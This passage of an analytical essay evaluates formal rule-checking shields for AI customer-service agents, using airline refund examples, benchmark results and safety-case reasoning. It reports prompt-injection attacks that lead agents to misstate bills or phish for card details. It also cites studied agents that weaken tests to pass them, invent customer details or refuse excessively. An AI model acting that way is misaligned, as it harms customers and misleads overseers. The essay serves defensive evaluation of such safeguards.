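Nothing limits s to 1, because someone who has found the gap can use it repeatedly. News of the gap may also attract people who would never have tried to cheat the unshielded agent. The general formula therefore compares two situations directly:

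> Reduction = 1 − (breaches in the wrongly allowed set, with the shield) / (all breaches, without the shield)

The rules determine which breaches can count in the numerator, but the number that occur depends on what the agent, customers and attackers do once the shield is running. The airline therefore cannot calculate the reduction from the rules and its old logs alone.

A blocking shield only removes possible histories, so the set it wrongly allows can never be larger than the set the policy forbids. This limits the kinds of breach that can happen, but a kind that remains can become more frequent. For example, the rule requiring confirmation for every account change made the agent far more likely to leave a compromised account open.

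The airline's behavior can change too. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can delete a rule from the model's instructions once software enforces it, which saves processing and may help the model follow the remaining rules. The paper adds that keeping the rule can help the agent act correctly the first time. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 refunds need approval and the airline deletes rule 2 from the instructions, believing that the shield enforces it. The agent would no longer know that approval is necessary, and could skip it up to 1,000 times instead of 50 times with the rule left in. That would be five times as many breaches as the agent committed with no shield.

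### LeanGuard measured by its own rules

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark with retail, airline and telecom policies. They used five of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and another language model played the customer. Each model attempted every task once without a shield, once with LeanGuard refusing calls without explanation, and once with LeanGuard naming the rule that each refused call had failed.

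The team replayed the unshielded runs through LeanGuard's rules and found at least 33 forbidden calls that had executed and changed data, in 28 of 1,390 runs (2.0%). Seventeen broke a rule about the order of events, such as identifying the customer before acting, 14 broke a rule about the current state of the data, and three broke an outright prohibition (one call broke two kinds of rule). The true number is probably higher, because the replay could not check consent and missing confirmation was a common reason for refusals when LeanGuard was active.

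With LeanGuard running, no forbidden call executed, and none of the 1,702 calls it stopped took effect. As the paper acknowledges, the violation count had to be zero, because LeanGuard sends a call to its tool only after its rules allow it, and the experiment used the same rules to count violations. The result confirms that the software around the evaluator worked and that no call bypassed the shield, but the count would also have been zero if someone had typed 2000 instead of 200 in the rules.

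The team also used LeanGuard's specification to score two other guardrails, which makes the comparison less informative than it looks, because LeanGuard cannot violate that specification. ToolSafe, which uses a language model to check calls, left violations in 1.6% of runs, and Progent, which applies symbolic permission rules, left them in 2.6%. Neither result differed significantly from having no guardrail.

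The premise that an unshielded agent may do anything also needs qualifying. In the replay, the unshielded models made 312 calls that were malformed or used tools they did not have, and none of those calls changed any data. A shield deserves credit only for blocking actions that the tools would have carried out.

The models completed slightly fewer of these tasks with a shield. They completed 72.7% without one, 70.9% with LeanGuard and feedback, and 68.9% with bare refusals. Only the drop with bare refusals was statistically significant. With feedback, success fell by 7.9 points in retail and rose slightly in the other two domains. One retail rule that is stricter than the benchmark's policy accounted for 158 blocked calls, which may explain part of the drop.

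### LeanGuard measured by the original policy

To measure compliance with the policy itself, Sankar and colleagues had the largest Qwen model read each run and flag executed calls that broke the benchmark's written policy. It flagged 9.7% of runs without a shield, 5.6% with bare refusals and 6.5% with feedback. The shield eliminated violations of the formal rules, but it reduced flagged runs by only about two fifths with bare refusals and a third with feedback. LeanGuard had allowed every call in the runs that the model still flagged.

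Not all of these runs are failures of translation. The team audited the 88 runs flagged under LeanGuard with feedback and sorted the 97 calls in question by the judge's complaint.

| What the judge objected to | Calls | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No consent in the dialogue, although LeanGuard had a recorded confirmation | 38 | A judge error or a false record of consent |
| A breach of a rule that depends on facts the judge did not see, such as a phone line being abroad | 22 | A judge error |
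| The order in which the agent handled the customer's requests | 14 | A judge error, because the policy does not regulate this |
| A transfer to a human agent | 11 | A rule missing from the specification |
| No consent for an action that LeanGuard allows without confirmation | 7 | A missing rule or a judge error |
| A call that only read data | 3 | Unclear |
| Other behavior that the Lean rules do not cover | 2 | Unclear |

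The false records of consent come from the unverified confirmation step, not from the translation. In one case the recorded approval omitted the customer's limit on the payment. Besides premature transfers, the audit found that the specification lacked other requirements, such as a limit on the total mobile data a customer may add.

At most 20 of the 97 calls come from the groups in which a missing rule is a plausible explanation. They occurred in about 19 runs, or 1.4% of those the judge evaluated. If the judge made its other complaints equally often in the unshielded runs, and all of them were mistaken, real breaches fell from about 4.6% to 1.4%, a reduction of 69%. If the 38 complaints about consent were all justified, the reduction was about 46%. Both figures are rough because the judge may also have missed breaches, it graded runs produced by its own model, and its mistakes may differ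 when a shield is present. Still, the judge's errors probably make the shield look less effective than it was.

### Prompt injection and harm without a tool call

The strongest results come from DTap, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, in which an attacker uses hostile text to try to take control of an agent. Direct attacks put the text in the user's request, and indirect attacks hide it in data the agent reads. With LeanGuard, the success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for direct attacks and from 22.3% to 3.8% for indirect attacks.

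However, Sankar and colleagues ran these tests in a read-only setting, where LeanGuard let the agents read the customer's records and public data but not change anything. Success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In travel, finance and law, no direct attacks succeeded, but no harmless tasks did either. A shield with such a specification has a small wrongly allowed set mainly because it allows very little.

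Protection need not reduce success on harmless tasks this much. In the telecom domain, harmless tasks rarely require changes, so their success rate stayed at about 75% while that of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Part of the overall loss also appears to come from a configuration problem in the medical tests, where LeanGuard refused to register patients. This was the first refusal in 992 of the 1,918 harmless cases that agents solved without LeanGuard and failed with it. Excluding the medical domain, success on harmless tasks fell from 60.2% to 24.3%.

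In all 289 attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard, the shield had allowed no call that changed data, and in 158 of them it had allowed no call of any kind. The agents did harm through their replies, by misreporting the amount of a bill, asking customers for passport or card details on a false pretext, or giving a manipulated diagnosis. Among customer-service and travel attacks that the benchmark scores only on the reply, the success rate fell only from 41.0% to 30.2%. If a usage policy also covers what the agent tells people, all such replies belong to the wrongly allowed set, however well the rules about tools were translated.

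Each attack came from a fixed benchmark and was run against the agent with and without the shield. The results are therefore good evidence about attackers who don't know the shield exists, but they don't measure s for attackers who have studied the rules. Those attackers could switch from payments to replies as easily as the thief switched from confirmation to approval.

### How much of a policy a program can enforce

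The wrongly allowed set also depends on how many of the policy's clauses can become formal rules. Hong and colleagues examined 126 safety and security requirements from three agent benchmarks and judged that software could enforce 93 of them (74%) with fixed logical checks. These were 42 of 51 for τ²-bench, 17 of 18 for a car's voice assistant, and 34 of 57 for an assistant that handles medical records. Nearly all of the 93 need only simple checks, such as whether the person cancelling a ticket owns it, but five need methods that track the order of events or the flow of information.

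The other 33 requirements concern matters such as tone, invented information, the steps of a conversation, and common sense. One airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest that a company could instead block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce this check, but the check deliberately mistranslates the rule. A passenger who writes "I want money for this delay" has asked explicitly, but the shield would still block the tool.

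For a shield, 74% is probably too high. The team counted six kinds of mechanism, including fixed reply templates, which control what the agent tells the customer. Language models also wrote the medical policy, because few benchmarks include precise rules. Of the 80 the team reviewed, 49 have no safety policy. A requirement that software could enforce still needs a correct translation. For the medical assistant, the team built checks for only 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements. A check for one more already existed, and the other ten needed medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

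The figure supports the claim that a shield has something to prevent. When Hong and colleagues gave models the rules only as instructions, between 20% and 78% of runs broke at least one enforceable rule. On the airline tasks, the rate was 52% for GPT-4o and 20% for the newer GPT-5. These rates are much higher than the 2.0% from LeanGuard's replay, partly because they count calls that a check would have rejected, even if those calls changed no data. But 74% of the requirements may not account for 74% of the breaches or of the harm.

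### The record of verified software

Verified programs have a longer history than verified shields, and researchers have searched some of them hard for errors. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months on three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several servers and comes with machine-checked proofs. The team found 16 bugs:

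- Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, or in the libraries and runtime on which it relies.
- Three were in the verification tools.
- Two were in specifications.

The team found no bugs in the protocols, the intricate procedures the servers use to coordinate, although it looked specifically for them. It counted 12 protocol bugs in a sample of one year's bug reports for four widely used unverified systems.

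This contrast suggests that the proofs worked where they applied, but it can't show how much they helped. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more features and users. In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that the comparison should be with systems checked by other techniques using the same resources. The objection also applies to shields. An airline might prevent more breaches by putting the effort of a proof into testing an unproved shield, and none of these studies compares the two.

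One of the specification bugs shows why such errors often do no harm. Networks sometimes deliver the same request twice, and a server should carry it out only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The original servers nevertheless behaved correctly. The team explains that a verified component can fail only if a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier hides a mistake in the code.

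A shielded agent has a similar safeguard if it also has the policy in its instructions. A large refund goes out without approval only if the agent skips the approval and the specification fails to require it. If the agent skips approval for 5% of the refunds that need it, and the model translating the policy has a 10% chance of losing the rule, the expected rate of such breaches is 0.5%, provided the two mistakes are independent. They may not be, because a clause that misleads that model may also mislead the agent, and the shield will then allow the payments that the agent wrongly makes.

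Compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, provide another test. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output matches the source. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested, including CompCert, silently produced wrong code at some point. But CompCert's silent errors were in its unproved front end, which reads the source code. The team found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages after about six years of processor time, though the other compilers had many bugs in those stages.

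The tests also exposed a specification error in CompCert. Its formal description of the PowerPC processor left out the size limit on a number inside one instruction, so the proof allowed the compiler to produce instructions that the processor does not have. The assembler, which runs next, rejected them. An airline's payment system could similarly catch a shield's mistake, for example by refusing any refund larger than the ticket price.

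The record strongly supports the premise that only errors outside the proof remain possible, but it supports more weakly the premise that few such errors remain when the specification comes from a usage policy. CompCert's specification describes a programming language and processors, which have detailed standards and manuals. Even there, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) identifies several places where an error could still lead to wrong code, from the formal descriptions of the languages to the ways the compiler calls unproved algorithms.

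### Gaps that cancel the benefit

A vacuous rule is the clearest counterexample to the claim that the wrongly allowed set is small. If the formula restricts an action named `pay` but the tool is called `issue_refund`, the shield allows every refund that the policy forbids. Then g is 1 and the reduction is zero, yet the soundness theorem still holds and the shield's log shows no errors.

Experts also write vacuous checks. Fonseca and colleagues found one in Chapar, in an example program that uploads a photo and then posts an announcement. A reader who sees the announcement should also see the photo, and the program was meant to report a fault if the photo was missing. But it checked for a missing announcement instead, just after confirming that the announcement was there, so it could never report a fault. Verifying this program therefore established nothing about the photo.

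Automated checks can at least find vacuous rules. It is harder to notice a gap that is small by every count except cost.

Suppose the 150 unconfirmed refunds average $90 and the 50 unapproved ones average $1,500. The unshielded agent then pays out $13,500 in unconfirmed refunds and $75,000 in unapproved ones. A shield without the approval rule prevents 75% of the breaches but only 15% of the losses. Even if no thief changes tactics, g is therefore about 0.85 when measured by money lost, compared with 0.25 when measured by number of breaches.

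This unfavorable pattern may be common. Companies add thresholds, exceptions and second signatures to the actions that could cost them most, and complicated clauses are easier to mistranslate. Rule 2, for example, has a threshold, an approval and an exception, while rule 1 has a single condition. If an outcome would be catastrophic, such as a tool call that refunds every open booking at once, a single gap that permits it can outweigh everything else the shield prevents. The average reduction is then the wrong measure, and the airline needs to know whether that history is in the wrongly allowed set. A solver can check this if the specification represents the relevant events.

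### Correcting a rule and correcting a model

The claim that specifications are easier to correct than models is largely right. Someone who finds the mistyped threshold can change 2000 to 200 and rerun the tests, and the correct limit will apply from the next request. A model has no such line to edit. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 made violations rarer in the tests by Hong and colleagues but did not eliminate them.

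CompCert was corrected after Yang and colleagues reported problems. Its main developer extended the proof to more of the front end, including the conversions between number types that had caused trouble.

But people have to discover an error before they can correct it, and being able to read a specification does not ensure that they will. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026) examined how open-source projects use bounded model checking, which searches all of a program's behavior up to a fixed limit. It found specification errors in 35 harnesses, the small programs that set up these checks, across ten projects.

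AI agents may now do some of this searching. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for building verified software, included an audit in which agents looked for defective specifications. They tried to prove that a specification was false of the reference program, that nothing could satisfy it, or that it contradicted another specification. The audit confirmed 38 defects in 9 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 and Codex found 30, with 25 in common. Together they account for all 38, so these counts do not show how many defects both missed. Some of the proofs needed a reference program that already behaved correctly. An airline has no such program for its refund policy, although past decisions by experienced supervisors could partly take its place.

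Mutation tests can also alter the program instead of the specification. *MutDafny* (2025) introduces small errors into programs written in the verification language Dafny. If a faulty program still passes verification, its specification may be too weak. A shield can be tested similarly by instructing an agent to break the usage policy. Any forbidden payment the agent makes reveals a gap. Unlike a replay of old logs, this test also shows how the agent's behavior changes when the shield refuses a payment.

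One disadvantage of a specification compared with a model is that a gap in its rules stays open until someone edits them. A model's lapses are partly random, so a trick that works once may fail the next time. A thief who learns that the shield never requires a supervisor must still get each request past the agent, but can rely on the shield to allow every request the agent proposes.

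## Whether rules that are too strict cost less than rules that are too loose

An airline that fears such gaps can make its formal specification stricter than its usage policy wherever the translator has doubts. Mondl and colleagues report that people in high-stakes settings did this in field tests, writing overly restrictive policies to minimize risk. Sankar and colleagues report that LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, 164 of them only because of the two rules that go beyond the policy. Whether the precaution is worthwhile depends on what the extra strictness guarantees and how much harm the extra blocks do.

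### Why strictness preserves prohibitions but not obligations

The proof about the shield establishes S ⊆ F, meaning that the system produces only histories that the specification allows. With P again standing for the histories that the usage policy allows, the rest takes two lines:

Let S be the set of histories the shielded system can produce, F the set its formal rules allow, and P the set the intended policy allows. Verification shows that S ⊆ F. If the rules allow nothing the policy forbids, then S ⊆ F ⊆ P, so the system obeys the policy even if the rules are too strict. If the rules allow some history the policy forbids (F ⊈ P), then S ⊆ F does not rule that history out.

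A specification that is wrong only in being too strict therefore still gives the airline the guarantee it wanted, but makes the agent less useful. In the extreme case, the agent fails most harmless tasks, as happened in LeanGuard's read-only tests. If the specification is too loose in even one place, the airline loses the guarantee, although the breach this permits may never happen.

Erring on the side of strictness works only if the specification is strict everywhere. A ban on refunds after midnight does not make up for a missing approval rule during the day.

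The argument also fails for obligations, because the premise F ⊆ P cannot hold for them. Rule 3 forbids any history in which the deadline for freezing a defrauded account passes without a tool call. A shield that can only block tool calls cannot prevent such a history, so F contains it however strict the rules are.

Making a rule stricter can remove histories in which the agent does its duty, but it can't add any. For example, the mistaken rule that every account change must be confirmed blocks the freeze. The asymmetry between strict and loose errors therefore holds only if P means the histories that break no prohibition.

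### When extra strictness is worth its cost

Even for prohibitions, the guarantee has a price. Suppose a stricter rule avoids *a* wrongful approvals and adds *b* wrongful blocks. If the average cost of each kind of error is known, the decision is simple:

> Accept the stricter rule if b · (cost of a wrongful block) < a · (cost of a wrongful approval)
>
> That is, if (cost of a wrongful approval) / (cost of a wrongful block) > b / a

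The benchmark that An and colleagues ran on Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks provides numbers for this rule. The system judged 563 pairs of questions and answers about policy documents three times each, for a total of 1,689 decisions. The answer deserved approval in 1,131 of them and did not in the other 558. These decisions are about statements rather than tool calls, so they illustrate the rule but don't measure any shield. The table counts every verdict other than VALID as a rejection. It also includes LINC, another system that translates text into logic, and a trivial checker that rejects everything.

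| Method | Wrongful approvals, of 558 | Wrongful rejections, of 1,131 | Soundness | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 27 | 814 | 98.4% | 28.0% |
| Two of three translations agree | 14 | 940 | 99.2% | 16.9% |
| All three translations agree | 10 | 962 | 99.4% | 14.9% |
| LINC | 1 | 1,056 | 99.9% | 6.6% |
| Reject everything | 0 | 1,131 | 100% | 0% |

Requiring all three translations to agree avoids 17 wrongful approvals and adds 148 wrongful rejections, or about 8.7 wrongful rejections for each wrongful approval avoided. The requirement is therefore worthwhile only if a wrongful approval does more than about 8.7 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection.

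On these figures, requiring two of three translations to agree is never the best of the three options. Compared with using one translation, it adds 126 rejections and avoids 13 approvals, or 9.7 rejections per approval avoided. Requiring all three to agree adds another 22 rejections and avoids 4 more approvals, or 5.5 per approval. A company that finds the first step worthwhile would therefore also find the second worthwhile, although a difference of four approvals is too small to rely on.

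Unanimity is also a poor choice when a wrongful approval costs more than 16.9 times as much as a wrongful rejection. Rejecting everything would avoid its ten remaining wrongful approvals and add 169 wrongful rejections, or 16.9 for each wrongful approval avoided. A company with a cost ratio of 20 would do better to turn the checker off and send every answer to a person. Even at ratios between 8.7 and 16.9, other methods can cost less than unanimity. A single language model that reasoned at length before judging made 49 wrongful approvals and 509 wrongful rejections, which costs less than unanimity at ratios up to 11.6. LINC costs less than unanimity at ratios from 10.4 upward.

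The table also shows how a soundness of 99.4% can go with a recall of 14.9%. Soundness is the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not wrongful approvals, and only ten were. Recall is the share of the 1,131 answers deserving approval that the system approved, and it approved 169. A passenger with an approved answer needs a third figure, the share of approvals that were wrong, which was 10 of 179, or about one in 18.

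An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention. They chose it because their customers, whose chatbots handle thousands of exchanges a day, want to know how likely any one request is to be wrongly approved. They also state that false approvals do far more harm than false rejections in safety-critical work, but they do not measure the harm from either.

The best argument for stricter rules is that a rejection need not be final. The service explains each rejection, and a language model can use the explanation to revise the answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, with each check taking 5 to 15 seconds on average. If revision rescues a good answer, the wrongful rejection does little harm. On the benchmark, however, where nobody had vetted the policy models, ten rounds raised the share only from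 10.5% to 23.6%. Better translation is preferable to extra strictness where the airline can afford it, since vetting Ryanair's refund policy reduced both kinds of error.

For the airline's shield, whether a stricter rule costs less depends on the action. Suppose each wrongful block takes up $10 of a supervisor's time, and a stricter rule has the same exchange rate of 8.7 wrongful blocks for each wrongful approval it prevents. The rule then saves money only if a wrongful approval costs more than $87. It would be worth using for $1,500 refunds but not for $60 refunds, so the airline should not apply the same strictness to every call.

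### Blocks on protective actions

The $10 estimate assumes that a wrongful block only causes delay. If the blocked call would have frozen a defrauded account, the block may cost everything the thief then takes. If that is $5,000, one such block among 500 wrongful blocks raises their average cost from $10 to about $20, and the break-even point from $87 to $174. These rare blocks can therefore determine whether a strict rule is worthwhile, and a short trial may contain none of them.

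Mondl and colleagues published the Cedar rules that their system produced for an agent that handles medical records. Under the policy, the agent should mark an order as urgent only if the user has said so. According to comments in the code, an earlier rule contradicted the policy by blocking urgent orders even when the user had authorized them. The replacement rule searches the user's messages for expressions such as "right away" and "life-threatening". It still blocks an urgent order if the doctor conveys urgency in words that the search does not recognize.

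Another of these rules covers duplicates. If a new entry matches an earlier one, the policy requires the agent to confirm that the user wants both. The recorded runs contained no sign of such a confirmation, so the Cedar rule forbids all duplicates. It fired 89 times. Under this rule, an agent cannot record the same measurement twice in a session, even if two real readings gave the same value and the doctor needs to know that the patient is stable.

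A designer can limit this damage by reserving strict conditions for calls that pay out money or change a treatment, and broadly permitting calls that stop a loss. This division is imperfect, because freezing an innocent traveler's account also does harm. But the airline can usually unfreeze an account, whereas it may never recover money that a thief has withdrawn.

### What the agent does after a block

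A block also changes the rest of the conversation. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on airline and retail tasks, with and without a verifier that rejected calls and explained why. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely, meaning with the right result and no violation. The extra planning and checking also made the models process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential result in their survey but give it the lowest grade of certainty, because it rests on one unreplicated study.

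The study is good evidence that verification uses computing power, but poor evidence that blocking prevents safe completion. Without any verifier, the same agents safely completed only 0% to 2.6% of tasks, so blocking could hardly have lowered that rate. Among runs with a verifier, agents reached the right result in 18.7% of those with a rejection but no technical error, compared with 21.3% of those with neither.

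Dantas and colleagues attribute the low figure to blocked agents looking for other unsafe routes, chiefly by inventing customer details. But agents without a verifier also invented details. When a customer hesitated to share personal information, one such agent looked up "John Doe" with a made-up postcode, which the software accepted.

The verifier also differed from a formal shield because it was a language model and because the system carried out the agent's latest proposal after three rejections in a row. Sah and colleagues add that such verifiers often failed to distinguish calls that change data from calls that only identify the customer. Some rejections were therefore too strict and hindered a step the policy requires.

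Deterministic rules with clear error messages have done better. Hong and colleagues wrote such rules by hand and found that agents completed at least as many tasks with them as without. On airline tasks, the success rate rose from 36% to 48% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 70% for GPT-5, but neither gain was statistically significant. On tasks for a car's voice assistant, GPT-5 had a statistically significant gain, from 59% to 72%. After reading the records of these runs, the team suggested that a blocked agent learns from the error message what was wrong and tries a permitted call instead of finishing with the wrong result.

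LeanGuard's experiments support this explanation. With bare refusals, the agents made 983 blocked calls while attempting 620 different actions. When LeanGuard named the rule that each call had failed and added a hint, they made 719 blocked calls while attempting 526. They also met the missing requirement and then carried out 9.1% of the refused actions, compared with 5.5% under bare refusals. Both shares are low partly because the policy forbids some of those actions whatever the customer confirms.

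All of this applies to rules that are mostly right. If a rule is wrong, a clear explanation teaches the agent the wrong rule. Suppose the shield stops an agent from freezing a defrauded account and explains that the customer must confirm the freeze first. A cooperative agent will then ask whoever is logged in to confirm, and that person may be the thief.

Automated repair has the same weakness. Sankar and colleagues had Lean search for a small change that would make a refused call acceptable, and prove that the rules allow the changed call. In tests on recorded refusals, the search succeeded for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a call's arguments, most often by sending a refund to the original payment method. But the proof shows only that the formal specification allows the call. If the translator had typed 20 instead of 200 in rule 2, a repair might reduce a legitimate $90 refund to $20,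 with a proof that the specification allows it, unless the separate check on the user's intent rejected the change.

Rules can make an agent overcautious even if no software enforces them. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) derived rules from past failures of coding agents and gave the rules to an agent as instructions. Abnormal runs, such as those where the agent weakened a test to make it pass, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and completed tasks rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. In at least 38% of the runs with the rules, the agent neither misbehaved nor finished the task. Dai and Wang name excessive refusal as the main weakness of their method.

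### Safeguards that people switch off

Strict rules can lose all of their logical advantage if people turn off the shield. Mondl and colleagues write that overly narrow policies make agents so much less useful that developers disable the protections entirely. They give no figures, and nobody seems to have published any for agents. People also get around other safeguards, as when hospital staff click past medication alerts or factory workers bypass machine guards that slow them down.

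Switching off the shield breaks the proof's assumption that every consequential call passes through it. A strict specification ensures F ⊆ P, but while the shield is off, S ⊆ F no longer holds, and the agent can do whatever its tools permit.

A simple comparison shows how much this matters. Let V be the number of breaches without a shield. Suppose a strict shield stops all of them while it is running, but staff keep it off for a share d of the time. A looser shield stays on permanently and lets through a share g of the breaches. If nothing else changes, then:

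> Breaches with the strict shield = d · V
>
> Breaches with the looser shield = g · V

The strict shield is better only if d is smaller than g. In the earlier example, where the shield lacked the approval rule, g was 0.25. If staff found a flawless shield irritating and kept it off for more than a quarter of the time, it would prevent fewer breaches than the defective one. The strict shield compares more favorably when the breaches allowed by the gap are expensive, since the same missing rule let through about 85% of the losses.

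Staff have reason to be irritated even when the shield makes few mistakes per request, because most of its blocks can still be mistakes. The checks that Hua and colleagues ran on recorded sessions raised false alarms in 6.7% of sessions without a violation. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), a study of guards that stop agents from acting on outdated information, cites formal monitors that fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. Suppose 200 of 10,000 refund requests would end in a breach, and a shield stops all 200 but also blocks 6.7% of the others. About 657 of its 857 blocks, or roughly three in four, are then mistakes. At 29.3%, more than nine in ten are. A manager who reviews these blocks could reasonably conclude that the shield mostly gets in the way, even though it has prevented every breach.

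People can exempt one tool or widen one permit instead of turning off the whole shield. Doing so solves the immediate problem and attracts less attention.

### Why a block rate cannot separate correct strictness from error

Some evaluations treat a high rate of blocking as a success. Hong and colleagues' medical-records benchmark had a policy with 88 rules, 23 of which they enforced with hand-written code. Mondl and colleagues ran the policy through their Cedar pipeline, added some rules copied from that code, and replayed the recorded runs to see which Cedar would have blocked. The runs covered 300 ordinary tasks in three setups. Because Cedar's rules mainly restrict changes to records, the team reported separate figures for runs in which the agent tried to write something.

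| Setup | Runs with an attempted write | Runs Cedar blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic web requests | 89 | 89 |
| Purpose-built tools | 84 | 79 |
| Purpose-built tools with the 23 hand-written rules | 86 | 85 |

Mondl and colleagues interpret these results as showing that their rules enforce more of the policy than the 23 hand-written ones do. But none of the 300 tasks was designed to provoke a violation, and a shield that blocked every write would have scored 100% in each setup. They state that they did not measure how useful the agent would remain.

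Let v be the share of these runs that break the policy, t the share of violating runs that the shield blocks, and w the share of compliant runs that it blocks. Then:

> Block rate = v · t + (1 − v) · w

The rate alone cannot determine v, t and w. The team would see 100% if every run broke the policy and Cedar caught them all (v = 1, t = 1), but also if no run broke it and Cedar blocked everything (v = 0, w = 1).

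There is evidence for both readings. The policy requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain explicit confirmation before any write. The two rules about this fired 416 times each, more than any other rule. Many of these blocks may be correct, because an agent that writes without asking does break the policy.

Other rules are stricter than the hand-written checks they replace. For example, the hand-written code checks in the database that a patient exists. Cedar could not query the database during the replay, so its rule requires the agent to have come across the patient's record earlier in the run. That rule fired 175 times. It would block an agent that received a correct patient number from a doctor and used it immediately.

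According to the published totals, agents completed 67% of the 300 tasks with the 23 hand-written rules in force, and Cedar would have blocked 167 of the 300 runs. Cedar would therefore have blocked at least 67 runs in which the agent did what the benchmark asked and broke none of the 23 rules. Somebody has to read those runs to determine whether the agent broke another part of the policy or Cedar was too strict.

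A replay also overstates how much work a shield would prevent, because a recorded agent cannot respond to a refusal. A live agent might have asked for the missing confirmation and then completed the write.

Paired cases can separate the explanations. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* uses pairs of scenarios in which the data changes before the agent acts. The change makes the action wrong in one version and does not matter in the other. The airline could test its shield with a $350 refund on a flight that departed as planned, once with a supervisor's approval and once without. A correct shield allows only the approved refund. A shield that blocks everything gets exactly one case in each pair right, and so does one that allows everything.

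### Complaints and the drift toward looser rules

After deployment, the airline is more likely to hear about rules that are too strict than rules that are too loose. A passenger whose refund the shield wrongly blocks is likely to complain, and the airline can find the responsible rule in the log. But a passenger who receives $1,900 without the approval that rule 2 requires has no reason to tell anyone.

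Wrongful blocks are generally easier to notice than wrongful approvals, but this depends on whether someone harmed by the error knows about it. If the agent pays a refund to the wrong card, the customer notices the missing money and calls, which exposes the wrongful approval. Some wrongful blocks stay hidden because the customer gives up, or because nobody connects an emptied account with the shield having blocked a request to freeze it.

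*StepGuard* (2026), which presents a trained model that checks agents' actions, suggests what complaints would miss. The developers examined all 575 of the model's errors on labelled benchmarks and found 307 false alarms and 268 missed dangers. Without the labels, many of the missed dangers would probably have gone unnoticed. The false alarms were also easier to explain, since 43.6% came from harmless uses of sensitive tools and 25.7% from suspicious material that the agent had handled safely. The missed dangers had more varied causes.

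Suppose the airline's shield makes 100 wrongful blocks and 20 wrongful approvals a month. Customers report 60 of the blocks, and the finance department discovers one of the approvals. If a wrongful block costs $10 and a wrongful approval $1,500, the blocks cost $1,000 a month and the approvals $30,000. But staff who change the rules only in response to reports will have 60 reasons to loosen them and one to tighten them, so nearly all their corrections will address the less expensive errors.

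Rewards for reporting could correct the imbalance in some cases. In the insurance scheme of Hua and colleagues, users lose a bond if their claim fails, but the payout for a real breach gives victims a reason to look for one. The payout also sets an explicit price for each breach, which is half of what the cost rule needs. A reward does not help when the only person who knows about a wrongful refund is the one who received it.

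The airline therefore has to search for wrongful approvals itself, and automatic searches miss some. The checks by Hua and colleagues found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The share rose to 79.8% when the agents' software recorded approvals and other relevant facts as structured data instead of leaving them in the conversation.

Correcting a rule that is too strict can also leave the policy too loose. If the translator omitted the exception for cancelled flights, passengers on those flights will complain that their refunds are stuck. An employee can end the complaints by restoring the exception or, more quickly, by deleting the rule that requires supervisor approval. But passengers won't complain about the unapproved refunds that follow a deletion, so no new complaints will reveal the mistake. Before accepting a change that loosens a rule, the airline should therefore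 rerun the histories that the rule correctly blocked, starting with an unapproved $350 refund for a flight that departed as planned.

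## How a safety case should treat the risk of a wrong specification

Before the agent pays its first refund, the airline has to decide whether the shielded system is safe enough to use. Railways, oil and gas operators and the British defense sector support such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the practice to a British committee of the 1970s. The committee found that detailed safety rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking and were often out of date soon after they took effect. Britain then required operators to assess their own risks and justify their precautions.

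A safety case starts from a top claim, which its writers divide into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The argument explains why the smaller claims together establish the larger one, and the context states the conditions under which it applies, such as the version of the agent and the tools it can call. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, such as the possibility that the translator dropped an exception. The writers must answer each defeater with evidence or accept it as a remaining risk.

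*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automated vehicles, separates the risk argument from the confidence argument. The risk argument covers how the design reduces each hazard, and the confidence argument covers why anyone should believe the risk argument. In the airline's case, "the shield blocks large refunds without approval" belongs to the risk argument, and "two experienced refund supervisors checked that rule" to the confidence argument.

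### A safety case for the refund agent

The top claim is that the agent, with the shield running, is acceptably safe to handle customers' refunds. This claim depends on five smaller claims, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Example of a defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The shield enforces the formal specification | A proof that Lean has checked | The airline installed a different version of the evaluator from the one in the proof |
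| The specification allows nothing the policy forbids | Validation: histories from a solver that refund staff judge, mutation tests, a second translation by someone else | *Approve* counts any employee's approval |
| The specification blocks nothing the policy requires | Validation: tests of required actions, blocked calls from a trial run | The shield demands the customer's confirmation before a freeze |
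| The policy covers the hazards | Hazard analysis with fraud and customer-service staff | The policy has no rule about splitting a refund |
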